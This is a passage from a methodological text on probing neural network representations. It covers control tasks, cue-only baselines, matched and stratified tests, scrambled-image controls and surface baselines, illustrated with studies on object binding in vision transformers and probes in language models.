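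The table should preserve the class balance. In Li and colleagues' data, 27.4% of pairs are same-object pairs, so about 182 of the 666 entries should be "same". If half the entries were "same", a probe that learned nothing would score 72.6% on the real task and 50% on the control task, and its selectivity would be 22.6 points. Experimenters should also count the labels of the patch pairs themselves and redraw the table if the share of "same" pairs is too far from 27.4%, because entries cover different numbers of patch pairs. Two different regions of 36 patches supply 1,296 pairs, but a single region paired with itself supplies only 630.

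The table also has to be symmetric, so that regions 3 and 17 get the same label whichever patch comes first, because a probe like Singal's gives the same answer in both orders. If each order had its own random label, the two labels would differ 2 × 0.274 × 0.726 = 40% of the time, and whenever they did, the probe would get one of them wrong. This would limit its control accuracy to roughly 80% and inflate the selectivity.

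A full quadratic probe may do well on this control task. If the region of a patch is linearly readable from its vector, the probe can convert both vectors into regions and store the whole table in its weights. A linear probe can't do this because it only adds two separate values. The diagonal quadratic probe has far fewer weights to store the table in. Li and colleagues found that the full quadratic probe beats the diagonal one, and concluded that the information about objects involves many dimensions. If the full probe had a similar lead on the arbitrary table, its greater capacity could explain their result instead.

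The labels in this table can contradict each other, as can pair labels shuffled one by one, but labels from real objects never do. An alternative control avoids this by sorting the 36 regions into random groups and labelling a pair "same" when both patches are in the same group. Groups of 13, 9, 9 and 5 regions give (169 + 81 + 81 + 25)/1,296 = 27.5% "same" pairs, very close to the real share. The probe can memorise this version more easily, because it has to learn only 36 group assignments instead of 666 separate labels. This will probably lower selectivity, so a study should state which version it used.

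Both versions test only whether the probe can memorise locations. To test whether it can memorise appearances, experimenters could instead sort patches by colour and texture and assign arbitrary labels to pairs of these categories.

A probe can be highly selective on any of these tasks without using any information about objects. A probe that measured only the distance between two patches would beat the majority-class baseline on the real labels but score close to it on the arbitrary ones. It would be selective because it relies on a real regularity, nearness, rather than on memorised labels.

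A partial remedy, modelled on the within-position control, is to shuffle the real labels among pairs of patches that are equally far apart. Distance would then be as useful in the control task as in the real one, so the subtraction would remove its contribution. But this works only for cues that the experimenters have thought of, and a probe that relied on another cue, such as similar colour, would still pass.

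## Measuring how far easier cues go

A control task can't detect whether a probe relies on nearness, so researchers measure secondary cues like this directly. They give a predictor only one cue, then score the probe again on test pairs where that cue is useless.

### From a list of cues to a matched test

The first step is to list everything besides the property itself that differs between the two labels. For IsSameObject, the list includes nearness, similar appearance, shared category and object size. Each cue gets its own cue-only baseline, on the same pairs and with the same metric as the probe. Another predictor should receive all the cues together, since weak cues can predict the label well in combination.

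A cue-only baseline shows how much of a probe's score a cue could explain, but not how much the probe relies on that cue. In a made-up example, a probe reaches an AUC of 0.85 and nearness alone reaches 0.80. Most of the probe's score may come from nearness, or the probe may use something else instead that works about as well. Telling these cases apart requires a test where nearness doesn't help predict the label.

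There are two ways to build such a test. Matching selects a subset of pairs in which the cue has the same distribution under both labels. Stratifying keeps all the pairs, sorts them into bins, such as ranges of distance, makes the comparison within each bin, and averages the results.

Researchers also have to decide whether to match the training pairs. A probe trained on ordinary pairs may have learned to rely on nearness, so it can do badly on matched pairs even if the representation encodes the property. If the training pairs are matched too, relying on nearness doesn't help during training, so the probe is more likely to learn to use other information.

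### The cue-only baselines of Li and colleagues

Li and colleagues include a rule that answers "same" if the distance between two patches is below a learned threshold. It is right on 77.16% of pairs, 4.6 points more than always answering "different". The quadratic probe on DINOv2-Large is right on 90.2%, another 13 points more, and makes 57% fewer errors than the distance rule.

Li and colleagues define "distance" as the distance between patch embeddings, so the rule tests whether two patches have similar embeddings, not whether they are close together in the image. They also describe the baseline as capturing dataset statistics and give one score without naming a layer. Both details fit the definition poorly, because distances between embeddings change from layer to layer, while distances in the image would be the same for every layer and network. Going by the definition, the study reports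 no baseline for nearness in the image.

Three further baselines train only a constant b and keep the network's own measure of how well two patches match. The measures are the cosine similarity of the patches' vectors, their dot product, and the attention score that the next layer would compute for the pair. Li and colleagues plot the results for each layer of DINOv2-Large and conclude that the quadratic probe captures more than similarity or attention alone.

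The cosine baseline is probably too weak to support that conclusion. The printed formula has a minus sign that would make similar patches score lower. This may be a misprint, and without it the score is σ(cos + b). If b minimises cross-entropy, as in the other pairwise probes, the average prediction has to be close to 27.4%, the share of same-object pairs, so the average of cos + b is near ln(0.274/0.726) = −0.97. A pair is classified as "same" only if cos + b is positive, which requires a cosine at least about 0.97 above the average. No cosine exceeds 1, so almost no pair can meet this requirement unless the average cosine is close to zero or negative.

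As described, this baseline would predict "different" almost every time and score about 72.6%, however informative the cosine is. Training a scale as well, as in σ(a·cos + b), would fix this with one more parameter. Choosing the threshold directly, as the 77.16% rule does, would also fix it.

### Category agreement

Shared category is a much stronger cue. *Objects as Addresses* drew pairs of patches from Pascal VOC, a collection of annotated photographs, following Li and colleagues' procedure. A predictor given only whether the two patches had the same category reached an AUC of 0.948.

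The AUC of a yes-or-no cue is (1 + hit rate − false-alarm rate)/2. For the category cue, the hit rate is the share of same-object pairs whose patches share a category, and the false-alarm rate is the share of different-object pairs whose patches do. The hit rate is 1 because two patches on one object always share a category. An AUC of 0.948 therefore means that about 10% of the different-object pairs also shared one. That rate is high for ordinary photographs, but the researchers had chosen images in which a category occurs more than once.

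Pairs from two instances of the same category are rarer in ADE20K. They made up only 1.0% of all pairs when the researchers reconstructed the protocol of Li and colleagues. A predictor with perfect category labels would therefore be 99% accurate even if it couldn't distinguish instances of the same category, such as two zebras. The ability to distinguish them would add at most one percentage point.

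Pairs from two instances of one category can account for only one point of the quadratic probe's lead over the class probe. This weakens Li and colleagues' argument that the lead shows the network encodes more than category. The rest of the lead may arise because the class probe has to name each patch's category, while the quadratic probe only has to judge whether two patches go together. Their pictures of overlapping deer are better evidence of binding than the accuracies, though the pictures show only a few scenes.

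### Matching pairs by offset

*Objects as Addresses* removes category as a cue by comparing only patches on objects of the same category in the same image. On such pairs from COCO, another collection of photographs, nearness alone still reaches an AUC of 0.79.

The researchers therefore also match pairs by offset, which is the distance and direction from one patch to the other. If the test includes two patches on zebra A, the second three rows down and one column right of the first, it must also include a pair with the same offset but one patch on each zebra. They keep at most 12 pairs per label at each offset so that common offsets don't dominate.

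The table applies this rule to an invented image with only three offsets.

| Offset | Distance | Same-zebra pairs | Different-zebra pairs | Pairs kept per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, 0) | 1.0 | 40 | 3 | 3 |
| (+3, +1) | 3.2 | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| (+6, +1) | 6.1 | 5 | 30 | 5 |

Before the pairs are matched on distance, a predictor that ranks them by nearness has an AUC of 0.86. Afterwards, every distance is equally common under both labels, so its AUC is exactly 0.5. Matching reduces the test from 113 pairs to 40.

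The researchers used matched pairs to compare several measures of how alike two patches are to a network. One is the cosine similarity of the patches' full representations. The others come from single attention heads. A head computes a query and a key for each patch, then compares each patch's query with the keys of all the patches to set its attention weights. These measures are the similarity of two patches' queries, the similarity of their keys, and the attention weights between them. The researchers chose the layer and head for each measure using separate images.

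The table gives AUCs on 101 held-out VOC images. The last column shows the best of the measures based on queries, keys and attention.

| Network | Full representation | Values | Best attention-side measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 0.593 | 0.598 | 0.644 |
| DINOv2 | 0.563 | 0.636 | 0.795 |
| DINOv2 with registers | 0.584 | 0.605 | 0.791 |
| DINOv3 | 0.605 | 0.596 | 0.810 |
| MAE | 0.621 | 0.700 | 0.812 |
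| CLIP | 0.627 | 0.648 | 0.779 |
| SigLIP | 0.550 | 0.581 | 0.737 |
| Supervised | 0.596 | 0.598 | 0.648 |

The full representations score between 0.55 and 0.63, not far above chance. The best attention-side measures score between 0.62 and 0.81 if the COCO results are included. MAE, the weakest network in the comparison by Li and colleagues, scores highest here.

The representations can contain the information despite the low scores in the first column. A head computes its queries and keys from the representation, so any information they contain about the pair was already there. Cosine similarity uses every direction in the vector, and most directions may carry appearance or category. A trained quadratic probe could pick out the useful directions. *Objects as Addresses* trains no such probe, so its results don't show how the 90.2% probe would do on matched pairs.

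Matching the offsets also changed which heads looked important. On unrestricted pairs, the selection procedure chose a DINOv2 head whose keys respond to both buses when a picture contains two. Another head's score fell from 0.82 to 0.63 once the offsets matched, so much of its original score had come from nearness.

### Removing appearance as a cue

Patches on the same zebra may still look more alike than patches on different zebras. To reduce this cue, the researchers paired different body parts in photographs of several people. A positive pair might be one person's head and torso, and a negative pair might be one person's head and another person's torso. They balanced the labels for every combination of body parts and every offset, which left 35,100 pairs from 215 images.

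On these pairs, the similarity of DINOv2's full representations reached an AUC of 0.651. The paper also computes each patch's "attention address", the average position to which it attends in one head. The distance between two patches' addresses reached an AUC of 0.935. Skin colour and lighting could still link the parts of one person, so this test doesn't remove appearance cues completely.

The researchers pasted two identical copies of a zebra onto a background, using three zebras and three backgrounds. In all nine combinations, the copies had separate attention addresses in DINOv2 and DINOv3. When the researchers moved one copy, its address in DINOv2 shifted by 4.68 patches on average, while the other copy's address shifted by 0.98. Nine scenes are few, but appearance can't explain the result because the copies were identical.

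Because an address is itself a position, the researchers ran another check for nearness. They replaced the real attention with an artificial pattern that depends only on distance and, separately, with attention from a different image. On the matched VOC pairs, the DINOv2 addresses scored 0.870 with real attention, 0.518 with the artificial pattern and 0.523 with attention from the other image. The addresses therefore depend on the scene and not just on the grid layout.

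### Does binding level off above chance?

Singal studies nearness by measuring how a probe's answers change with distance. For two patches on the same object, d patches apart, the probability that the probe answers "same" roughly follows the curve

P = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

The first term shrinks with distance, falling to 37% of its value every λ patches. The second, c, is a constant floor. For DINOv3 on COCO, P falls from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 beyond 15 patches, with λ ≈ 5.5 and c ≈ 0.43. CLIP gives a similar curve.

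Large objects contain more distant pairs, so Singal stratifies by object size. The curves for different sizes almost coincide, which suggests that distance matters more than size. However, the drop in P from near to far pairs depends on the probe, ranging from 0.19 to 0.44 across three kinds of probe on DINOv3.

Singal accepts that some decay is expected, since nearby patches have similar features, and bases the argument on the curve's floor, c. Singal argues that c is far above chance at some layers, so nearness can't explain why the probe still links distant patches. The curve alone can't support this claim, because it includes only same-object pairs. P is a hit rate, so its chance level is the false-alarm rate at the same distance, or how often the probe answers "same" for equally distant patches on different objects.

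A hit rate of 0.43 beyond 15 patches would be good evidence of long-range binding if the false-alarm rate there were 0.10. If the false-alarm rate were also 0.43, the probe could not distinguish same-object pairs from other pairs at that range. A probe that used only distance would produce this result. Its answers would follow the share of same-object pairs at each distance in the training data, so its hit and false-alarm rates would be equal at every distance, and both would decay and then level off.

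The floor is also not high in itself. Singal trains on balanced pairs, so a probe that learned nothing would give every pair a probability of about 50% and have a floor of 0.5. The floors in the paper range from near zero to 0.53, so even the highest is only slightly above chance. Reporting the false-alarm rate beside each hit rate, or an AUC for each range of distances, would settle the question.

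### The same-class gap and occlusion

Singal reports false alarms by object class. The probe is less likely to classify two objects as different when they belong to the same class, by 13.5 points in DINOv2 and 12.5 in DINOv3. Stratifying by distance leaves a gap of 12.6 points, and stratifying by object size leaves 13.1, so neither cue can explain the gap. The probe must be using category or something correlated with it.

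For comparison, a classifier based on cosine similarity has a same-class gap of 4.8 points in DINOv2 and 6.0 in DINOv3. Singal chose its threshold to maximise balanced accuracy, which avoids the weakness in the cosine baseline of Li and colleagues. Singal concludes that feature overlap alone does not explain the probe's gap. But a gap in percentage points also depends on the classifier's overall accuracy. A classifier that guesses has no gap, so a weak one may have a small gap simply because it is weak. A fairer comparison would report each classifier's AUC separately for different-object pairs of the same class and of different classes.

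Stratifying can nearly eliminate an apparent effect, as it did with occlusion. Objects partly hidden behind others at first seemed to bind 8 to 10 points better than fully visible ones. After Singal stratified by size, the difference was 0.3 points in DINOv3 and −1.3 in DINOv2.

A cue such as object size can create a difference in accuracy between occluded and visible pairs even when occlusion itself has no effect. Suppose a probe is right on 95% of pairs from small objects and 65% of pairs from large ones, whether or not the object is occluded. If 70% of the occluded pairs but only 40% of the visible pairs come from small objects, overall accuracy is 86% on occluded pairs and 77% on visible ones, a nine-point difference due entirely to object size.

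In this example, the occluded objects are the smaller ones. Singal gives the opposite explanation, that occluded objects in ADE20K tend to be larger. But in the same paper, accuracy on same-object pairs falls as objects grow, so larger objects should have made occlusion look harmful. Perhaps the two analyses used different scores. The stratified result shows little or no effect of occlusion at a given size, but the reason for the original difference is unclear.

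### Surface baselines for text

In language models, the easiest cues are often the words themselves. A surface baseline is a classifier trained on word counts, text length or similar features instead of activations. Many studies use TF-IDF, a word count that gives more weight to words found in few texts.

*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) probes a language model for ten emotions. The probe is 63.6% accurate, compared with a chance level of 10%. With shuffled training labels it scores 10.6%, so the procedure doesn't leak the answers. But a TF-IDF classifier scores 54.6%, and a probe on the model's word vectors, before any layer has processed them, scores 54.5%. Word choice alone is enough to get 83% of the probe's margin over chance. The remaining nine points may come from the later layers.

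Sometimes a probe has no advantage over a classifier that uses easier cues. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked models 784 factual questions and recorded their activations just before they began to answer. One probe used these activations to predict whether the answer would be correct. Kazei compared it with the strongest of four classifiers that used the words of the question and, in some cases, its subject and expected difficulty.

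Difficulty is an obvious cue here. Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 62.2% of the well-known questions, 33.3% of the obscure ones and 19.5% of those about events after its training data ended. Predicting the most common outcome in each category is right 74.5% of the time, compared with 70.0% for always predicting that the model is wrong.

The probe beat the strongest surface baseline by 2.4 points on all questions and by 3.0 on those about earlier events. On obscure questions, it did 2.5 points worse. Scores varied by three to six points between test folds, so the surface baseline did as well as the probe. Kazei notes that the probe's score is the best of 29 layers, which favours the probe slightly.

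A second probe on the same activations had to predict whether the model would refuse to answer or give a wrong answer. It beat the surface baseline by 7.4 points, well outside the variation between folds. All the refusals were to questions about later events, and nearly all of these questions name a year, so the year is a strong clue. When Kazei restricted the test to later events, the margin grew to 9.6 points. The extra information may be quite specific, since refusals almost always begin with the same few words and the probe appears to detect that the model is about to produce them.

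These results don't carry over to every model. On another set of questions, the margin for predicting correctness was 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 24.9 for Llama 3.2 3B. Results can also differ between labels in one experiment. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) probes for the kinds of step that models take when they reason in writing. The probes beat the surface baseline overall, but the baseline scored slightly higher on steps that break a problem into parts, which tend to use stock phrases.

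### Misleading words and new sources

Matching can also reduce easier cues in text. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) used XSTest, a collection of safe and unsafe prompts that contain the same alarming words, to train probes that detect harmful requests. One safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process (a running program), and its unsafe counterpart asks how to kill a person. Text length had an AUC of 0.508 on these prompts, which is close to chance. The best surface classifier, which counted short strings of characters, still reached 0.728, so the matching had reduced the verbal cues without removing them. Probes on four models scored between 0.878 and 0.931.

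*Structured but Silent* (2026) takes a similar approach, with 220 queries whose wording is misleading about the capabilities needed to answer them. The probe got all three labels right for 60.45% of the queries, compared with 35.91% to 38.64% for the text baselines. One of these baselines used sentence vectors from another neural network. This makes the comparison more demanding, because a classifier trained on a few hundred word counts has no information about which words have similar meanings.

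Researchers can also test probes on data from a new source, where the cues may no longer predict the same labels. Tsatsos also applied the probes to OR-Bench, which other researchers had compiled. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) probed for language learners' proficiency in essays from nine collections. Their surface baseline used only text length, average sentence length and average word length. They tested on new essays from the same collections, then on whole collections left out of the training data. They measured performance with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large errors more than small ones.

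| Study | Test data | Metric | Surface baseline | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsatsos | XSTest | AUC | 0.728 | 0.878 to 0.931 |
| Tsatsos | OR-Bench | AUC | 0.640 | 0.669 to 0.840 |
| Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan | Same collections | Weighted kappa | 0.446 | 0.587 (mean) |
| Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan | New collections | Weighted kappa | 0.336 | 0.379 (mean) |

On OR-Bench, the probes' advantage ranged from 0.20 for one model to 0.03 for another. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions but 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, which suggests that they respond partly to the appearance of harm. For the essays, the average advantage over three simple measures of length fell from 0.141 to 0.043.

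A lower score on new data doesn't prove that a probe relied on cues, because the new labels may follow a different standard. They probably do when the essays were graded by different institutions. Comparing the probe with the surface baseline helps, because a change of standard should hurt both. In the essay study, the probes lost about twice as much as the baseline, so a change of standard is unlikely to fully explain the drop.

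Comparing a probe with a baseline is fair only if both learn from the same examples. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined a popular test of whether models can tell an evaluation from ordinary use. The test's 400 items are artificial multiple-choice questions and real user requests. A word-count classifier separates the two kinds with an AUC of 0.993, mostly through words like "choice" and "write". Noël points out that this doesn't show that word counts beat the probes, since the classifier trained on these items and the probes trained on others. But it does show that the test can't distinguish awareness of evaluation from sensitivity to format.

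### What matching costs

Each cue that is matched leaves fewer examples, which widens the confidence intervals. The COCO test in *Objects as Addresses* uses 1,414 of 5,000 images and about 660 of the 19,110 possible pairs in each. At some offset, most of the same-object pairs could be on buses and most of the different-object pairs on people, so category would again help tell them apart. Matching category at each offset as well ruled this out but left 1,263 images. Matching body parts left 215.

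Correcting for a cue instead of matching the sets on it adds uncertainty. Braun requires that a reader who sees only the text be unable to guess which of two sets an item belongs to, but few sets of test questions have a counterpart that meets this standard. Braun therefore subtracted an estimate of the effect of surface differences from the probe's result. That estimate varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the scores expected by chance, and including this uncertainty raised the one significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

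Matching also changes the population of examples. A test that requires two objects of one category covers only scenes with repeated objects, so a network's score may not apply to a photograph of one zebra on grass. Researchers can check this by also comparing objects of different categories. For DINOv2, the AUC of one attention-based measure was 0.866 when the two objects belonged to the same category and 0.845 when they didn't, so the restriction made little difference in this case.

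Matching pairs by distance and category can introduce a new cue. Neighbouring patches on different zebras must lie on either side of a border, while neighbouring patches on the same zebra can lie anywhere on that zebra. A predictor that detects borders could therefore beat chance on matched pairs at short offsets. The linear probe is a simple check for such cues because it never compares the two patches. If it scores well above 0.5 on matched pairs, some property of single patches, such as lying near a border, still predicts the label.

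Matching leaves in any cue that researchers did not list, and it cannot prove that no such cues exist. But if researchers matched on every visible difference between same-object and different-object pairs, even a perfect observer would score 0.5. Similar colour and an unbroken outline can be considered secondary cues, but people and networks also use them to work out what belongs together. Which cues to remove depends on the claim. To show that a network distinguishes two zebras, researchers have to remove category as a cue, but they can leave in the outline that separates the animals.

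## Building a control set and reading its accuracy

Researchers can't control for an unbroken outline by choosing matched pairs, because every whole object has one. To measure how much a probe depends on the outline, they have to alter the images, as Tartaglini and Lepori did with their scrambled shapes.

Tartaglini and Lepori test whether vision transformers use continuity in addition to proximity and similarity. These principles come from Gestalt psychology, which in the early twentieth century described how people tend to group elements that are close together (proximity), look alike (similarity) or form a continuous curve (continuity).

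### Two identical shapes

Each image contains two copies of one random shape, either a filled blob or an open curve 6 pixels thick. The copies have the same colour and texture, so similarity is much less useful for telling which copy a patch is on. They are only 5 to 12 pixels apart, so that nearness alone is not enough to solve the task.

The probe takes two patches from the shapes and predicts whether they lie on the same copy. It has the same quadratic form as Singal's. Tartaglini and Lepori train one on intact images for each layer of seven 12-layer networks, then test it on new intact images and two control sets. In the first control set, they rotate every patch that contains part of a shape by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. In the second, they rearrange the patches within each shape without rotating them.

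The cuts follow each network's patch grid, so patches of 14, 16 and 32 pixels required separate control sets. Cuts through the middle of patches would add edges inside them, and the probe might fail for that reason alone.

The gap between the copies is narrower than a patch, so one patch can contain parts of both. Anyone building a similar control set needs a rule for labelling or dropping these patches before scrambling the rest.

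### Results for seven networks

In the table below, each intact score is the highest over all layers, and each scrambled score is the highest over all layers and both control sets.

| Network (patch size in pixels) | Blobs, intact | Blobs, scrambled | Drop in points | Curves, intact | Curves, scrambled | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO (16) | 91.2% | 85.1% | 6.1 | 86.9% | 76.3% | 10.6 |
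| DINOv2 (14) | 98.7% | 87.2% | 11.5 | 97.3% | 80.7% | 16.6 |
| MAE (16) | 99.0% | 87.3% | 11.7 | 95.3% | 79.2% | 16.1 |
| Supervised (16) | 95.5% | 84.7% | 10.8 | 89.4% | 77.7% | 11.7 |
| Supervised (32) | 95.5% | 83.6% | 11.9 | 90.9% | 75.3% | 15.6 |
| CLIP (16) | 91.3% | 81.3% | 10.0 | 89.9% | 80.5% | 9.4 |
| CLIP (32) | 90.4% | 82.8% | 7.6 | 87.2% | 76.0% | 11.2 |

The majority-class baseline is 50.1%. The DINOv2 probe reaches 98.7% on intact blobs, which is 48.6 points above the baseline, and 87.2% on scrambled blobs, which is 37.1 points above it. Scrambling therefore reduces the probe's margin over the baseline by 11.5 points and leaves 76% of it.

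Tartaglini and Lepori conclude that the networks rely on continuity and other principles, such as proximity. The drop in every row supports their claim about continuity, and the high scrambled scores show that the probes can also use other information. The experiment doesn't identify that information or show how much each cue contributes.

### How far nearness could go

A predictor that used only the distance between two patches would score the same on intact and scrambled images, because scrambling doesn't change which copy each position belongs to. Tartaglini and Lepori don't report this cue-only baseline, but we can roughly estimate its accuracy from a simplified version of their images.

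Suppose each copy is a square of 4 by 4 patches, and the two squares lie side by side with no gap between them. There are 240 pairs of patches within the squares and 256 pairs across them, so the majority-class baseline is 51.6%. A distance rule that labels a pair "same" whenever its patches are at most 3.2 patches apart would be right on 220 of the pairs within squares and 182 of the pairs across them, or 81.0% of all pairs.

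Because the gap is narrow, nearness is misleading for pairs of patches on opposite sides of it, but most pairs do not span the gap. Real blobs are irregular and vary in size, so 81% is only a rough guide. Still, nearness could plausibly account for most of the 37.1 points that remain after scrambling.

### Why the parts need not add up

Removing a cue lowers accuracy only by the amount that the remaining cues can't make up for, so we can't read the 11.5 points as the share that comes from continuity and the 37.1 points as the share from everything else.

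For example, suppose a probe could reach 87.2% accuracy from nearness alone, 95% from the outline alone and 98.7% from both. Removing the outline would lower accuracy by 11.5 points, and removing nearness would lower it by 3.7. These losses add up to 15.2 points, although the probe with both cues is 48.6 points above the baseline. Either cue could provide the remaining 33.4 points, so they can't be attributed to just one.

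The split also depends on the scale used to measure accuracy. Scrambling raises DINOv2's error rate on blobs from 1.3% to 12.8%, which lowers the odds of a correct answer from 76:1 to about 7:1. After scrambling, 76% of the probe's lead over 50% chance remains when measured in percentage points, but only 44% remains when measured in log odds.

Taking the highest scores also affects the drop, because the 98.7% and the 87.2% may come from different layers. At the layer that scores 98.7% on intact blobs, scrambled accuracy can't be higher than 87.2%, so the drop there is at least 11.5 points on either control set, and the published drops are conservative in this respect. A cleaner comparison would choose the layer using separate intact images, then report its accuracy on the rotated and shuffled sets separately.

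### Filled blobs and thin curves

Scrambling probably changes filled blobs less than it seems to. This follows from how the images are made, though Tartaglini and Lepori don't test it. An interior patch of a blob has a single colour, so rotating it or swapping it with another interior patch doesn't change the pixels. In a square of 6 by 6 patches, 16 of the 36 are interior. Their vectors may still change in later layers, where self-attention brings in information from the altered border.

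A curve 6 pixels thick can't fill a patch of 14 pixels or more, so every patch on it contains some background. Almost any rotation or swap therefore changes the picture. If unchanged interiors help the probe on scrambled blobs, the drop should be larger for curves. It is larger in six of the seven networks, all but the CLIP network with 16-pixel patches. The drop averages 13.0 points for curves and 9.9 for blobs.

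However, curves also differ from blobs in that they can wind, which puts distant patches on the same copy and makes nearness a weaker cue. Without the outline, the probe would then have less information to use, and the drop in accuracy would be larger even if interiors had no effect. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs of interior patches and pairs of border patches would help distinguish these explanations.

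### Unfamiliar images

Neither the networks nor the probes were trained on these scrambled shapes, so some of the drop may come from distribution shift (a difference between the training and test data) rather than from the missing outline.

This effect can be large. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan et al., 2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a classifier trained on ordinary photographs fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a new classifier trained on the altered photographs reached 63.5%. So about 13 points of the original drop were due to lost information, and the other 63 to the first classifier not having been trained on such images.

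The shift is probably milder for scrambled blobs. Random blobs have no upright orientation, so a rotated patch looks much like an unrotated patch from another blob. But the borders between rotated patches have breaks and corners that intact blobs lack. A probe might classify these as boundaries between objects and so lose accuracy.

Researchers can test for this with a sham alteration, which has the side effects of the real one but keeps the structure under study. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) made one for image classifiers. They cut photographs into blocks, shuffled the blocks, copied the two-pixel strips along the block borders, and pasted only these strips onto the intact photographs. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each of three networks kept with a grid of 8 by 8 blocks.

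| Network | Strips only | Blocks shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, basic training | 54.0% | 6.9% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 55.4% | 34.4% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 91.1% | 34.7% |

The last two networks lose almost the same amount when the blocks are shuffled, but for different reasons. The strips alone cause about two thirds of the loss in the ResNet50 with modern training and 14% in ConvNeXtV2. These shares are upper limits for the effect of the added edges, because the strips also interrupt some real outlines. Researchers comparing several networks therefore need to measure the effect of a sham alteration on each one. For the blob experiment, they could paste strips from the scrambled shapes onto the intact ones.

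Researchers should also check what each alteration removed. Burgert and colleagues measured edges and fine texture in 800 photographs before and after altering them, using 6 by 6 blocks. Shuffling kept 17.6% of the edge structure and rotation kept 29.3%, while the texture measures did not change. Even a strong alteration leaves traces of what it was meant to remove, and networks may use them. *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (2021) reports that vision transformers confidently classify scrambled images that people can't recognise.

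Researchers who edit photographs may have to discard some of the edited images. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, compare images with and without a cue, such as the background behind a bird. They exclude pairs in which the edit failed, changed other content or left conspicuous traces. They also found that in later layers, replacing the activations at the cue's location no longer removed the cue's effect on the classifier's decision, which is a reason to alter the image itself and not just those activations.

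### Retraining the probe on the control set

Another check is to train a new probe on some of the altered images and test it on the rest. If the new probe does much better than the old one, the altered images still carry usable information that the old probe did not use correctly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the compute-heavy version of this method, which retrains a whole network for every alteration. In a probing experiment, only the small probe needs retraining.

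The two scores can differ greatly, as *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) shows for 25 networks. The researchers trained linear probes on photographs to tell whether a patch lies on the main object (the figure) or the background (the ground). They then filled figure and ground with random textures or colours, which removes cues such as fur against grass but keeps the outlines. They also made artificial images to test shape cues one at a time. In the symmetry images, for example, the regions labelled "figure" have mirror-symmetric edges.

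The last column below gives the best score of four simple rules based on the location or size of regions.

| Test images | Network | Probe trained on photographs | Probe retrained on such images | Best simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random textures | BEiT-3-Large | 98.6% | 99.7% | 94.4% |
| Random textures | FlexiViT-Base | 85.8% | 96.4% | 94.4% |
| Convex regions | BEiT-3-Large | 73.0% | 97.7% | 55.0% |
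| Parallel edges | DINOv2-Large | 65.2% | 89.5% | 62.7% |
| Symmetric edges | DINOv2-Large | 55.2% | 81.8% | 52.3% |

BEiT-3-Large scores 98.1% on ordinary photographs, so its probe loses no accuracy when the textures change and can't depend much on them. FlexiViT-Base drops from 95.8% to 85.8%, but retraining the probe brings it back to 96.4%. A probe can still separate figure from ground in the altered images, so the drop comes from how the original probe reads the vectors.

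The original DINOv2 probe barely beats the simple rules on the symmetry images, while the retrained one reaches 81.8%. The vectors carry information about symmetry, but the probe that finds figures in photographs makes little use of it. A researcher with only one of these scores might wrongly conclude that the network treats symmetric regions as figures (from the retrained score) or that it doesn't represent symmetry at all (from the original score).

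Testing the original probe shows whether the pattern it learned still works once the structure is removed, while retraining shows whether any pattern of the same mathematical form works. If a retrained probe scored 97% on DINOv2's scrambled blobs, the outline would not be necessary for telling the copies apart, though the original probe might still rely on it. If it scored 88%, the original probe's mismatch with the new images would explain very little of the drop.

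Retraining the probe can't correct for every effect of scrambling, because the network stays frozen. If scrambled images disrupt the network's computation, a new probe still receives the disrupted vectors. The remaining drop in accuracy may reflect both the loss of the outline and the network's poor handling of unusual images.

### What each result suggests

The table below lists the possible outcomes for a probe trained on intact data and tested on a control set. Scores count as equal if their difference is within the uncertainty estimated by resampling whole images.

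| Accuracy on the control set | Likely meaning | Other explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the majority-class baseline | The probe needs the structure that the alteration removed | The alteration also destroyed other information or made the data too unfamiliar | Try a sham alteration and retrain the probe |
| Between the baseline and the intact score | Other cues are enough for part of the score | Some of the structure survived, or unfamiliarity caused the drop | Score the surviving cues alone, then retrain the probe |
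| Equal to the intact score | The probe does not need the removed structure | The alteration changed too little | Measure what it removed, then test cases in which the remaining cues point to the wrong answer |
| Below the baseline | The probe uses a cue that now points to the wrong answer | The probe's threshold no longer fits, or the labels are reversed | Compute the AUC and check the labels |

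All seven networks in the blob experiment are in the second row. The experiment supports the claim that intact outlines help these probes, but the scores remain high without them, so a nearness baseline is needed on the same pairs.

Researchers could also run the check in the third row with blobs by selecting nearby pairs on different copies and distant pairs on the same copy. A probe that relied only on nearness would score well below 50%, while one that could follow the outline would stay above 50%.

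### A control that stays at chance

Some control sets remove everything that could predict the label. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, study networks that process text and an image together. The text comes first, so it can influence the vectors for the image. They ask a question about a picture of three coloured shapes, such as which shape is to the left of the green square, and train a linear probe to tell from a shape's vectors whether that shape is the one the question refers to.

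The control replaces the question with an empty text, a description of all the objects in the picture, or a description of three objects that are not in it. The pictures and labels stay the same. Each replacement text has its own new probes, trained on equal numbers of examples with each label. With the question, accuracy starts near 50% in the early layers and peaks in the middle to late ones. With each replacement, accuracy stays near 50% in every layer.

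This result is easier to interpret than a drop from 98.7% to 87.2%. Song and colleagues retrained the probes, so a mismatch between old probes and new data can't explain the low scores. These probes also find no cue to the label in the pictures alone. In the blob experiment, by contrast, the label depends on where the patches are, so an alteration that keeps their positions can't remove every cue.

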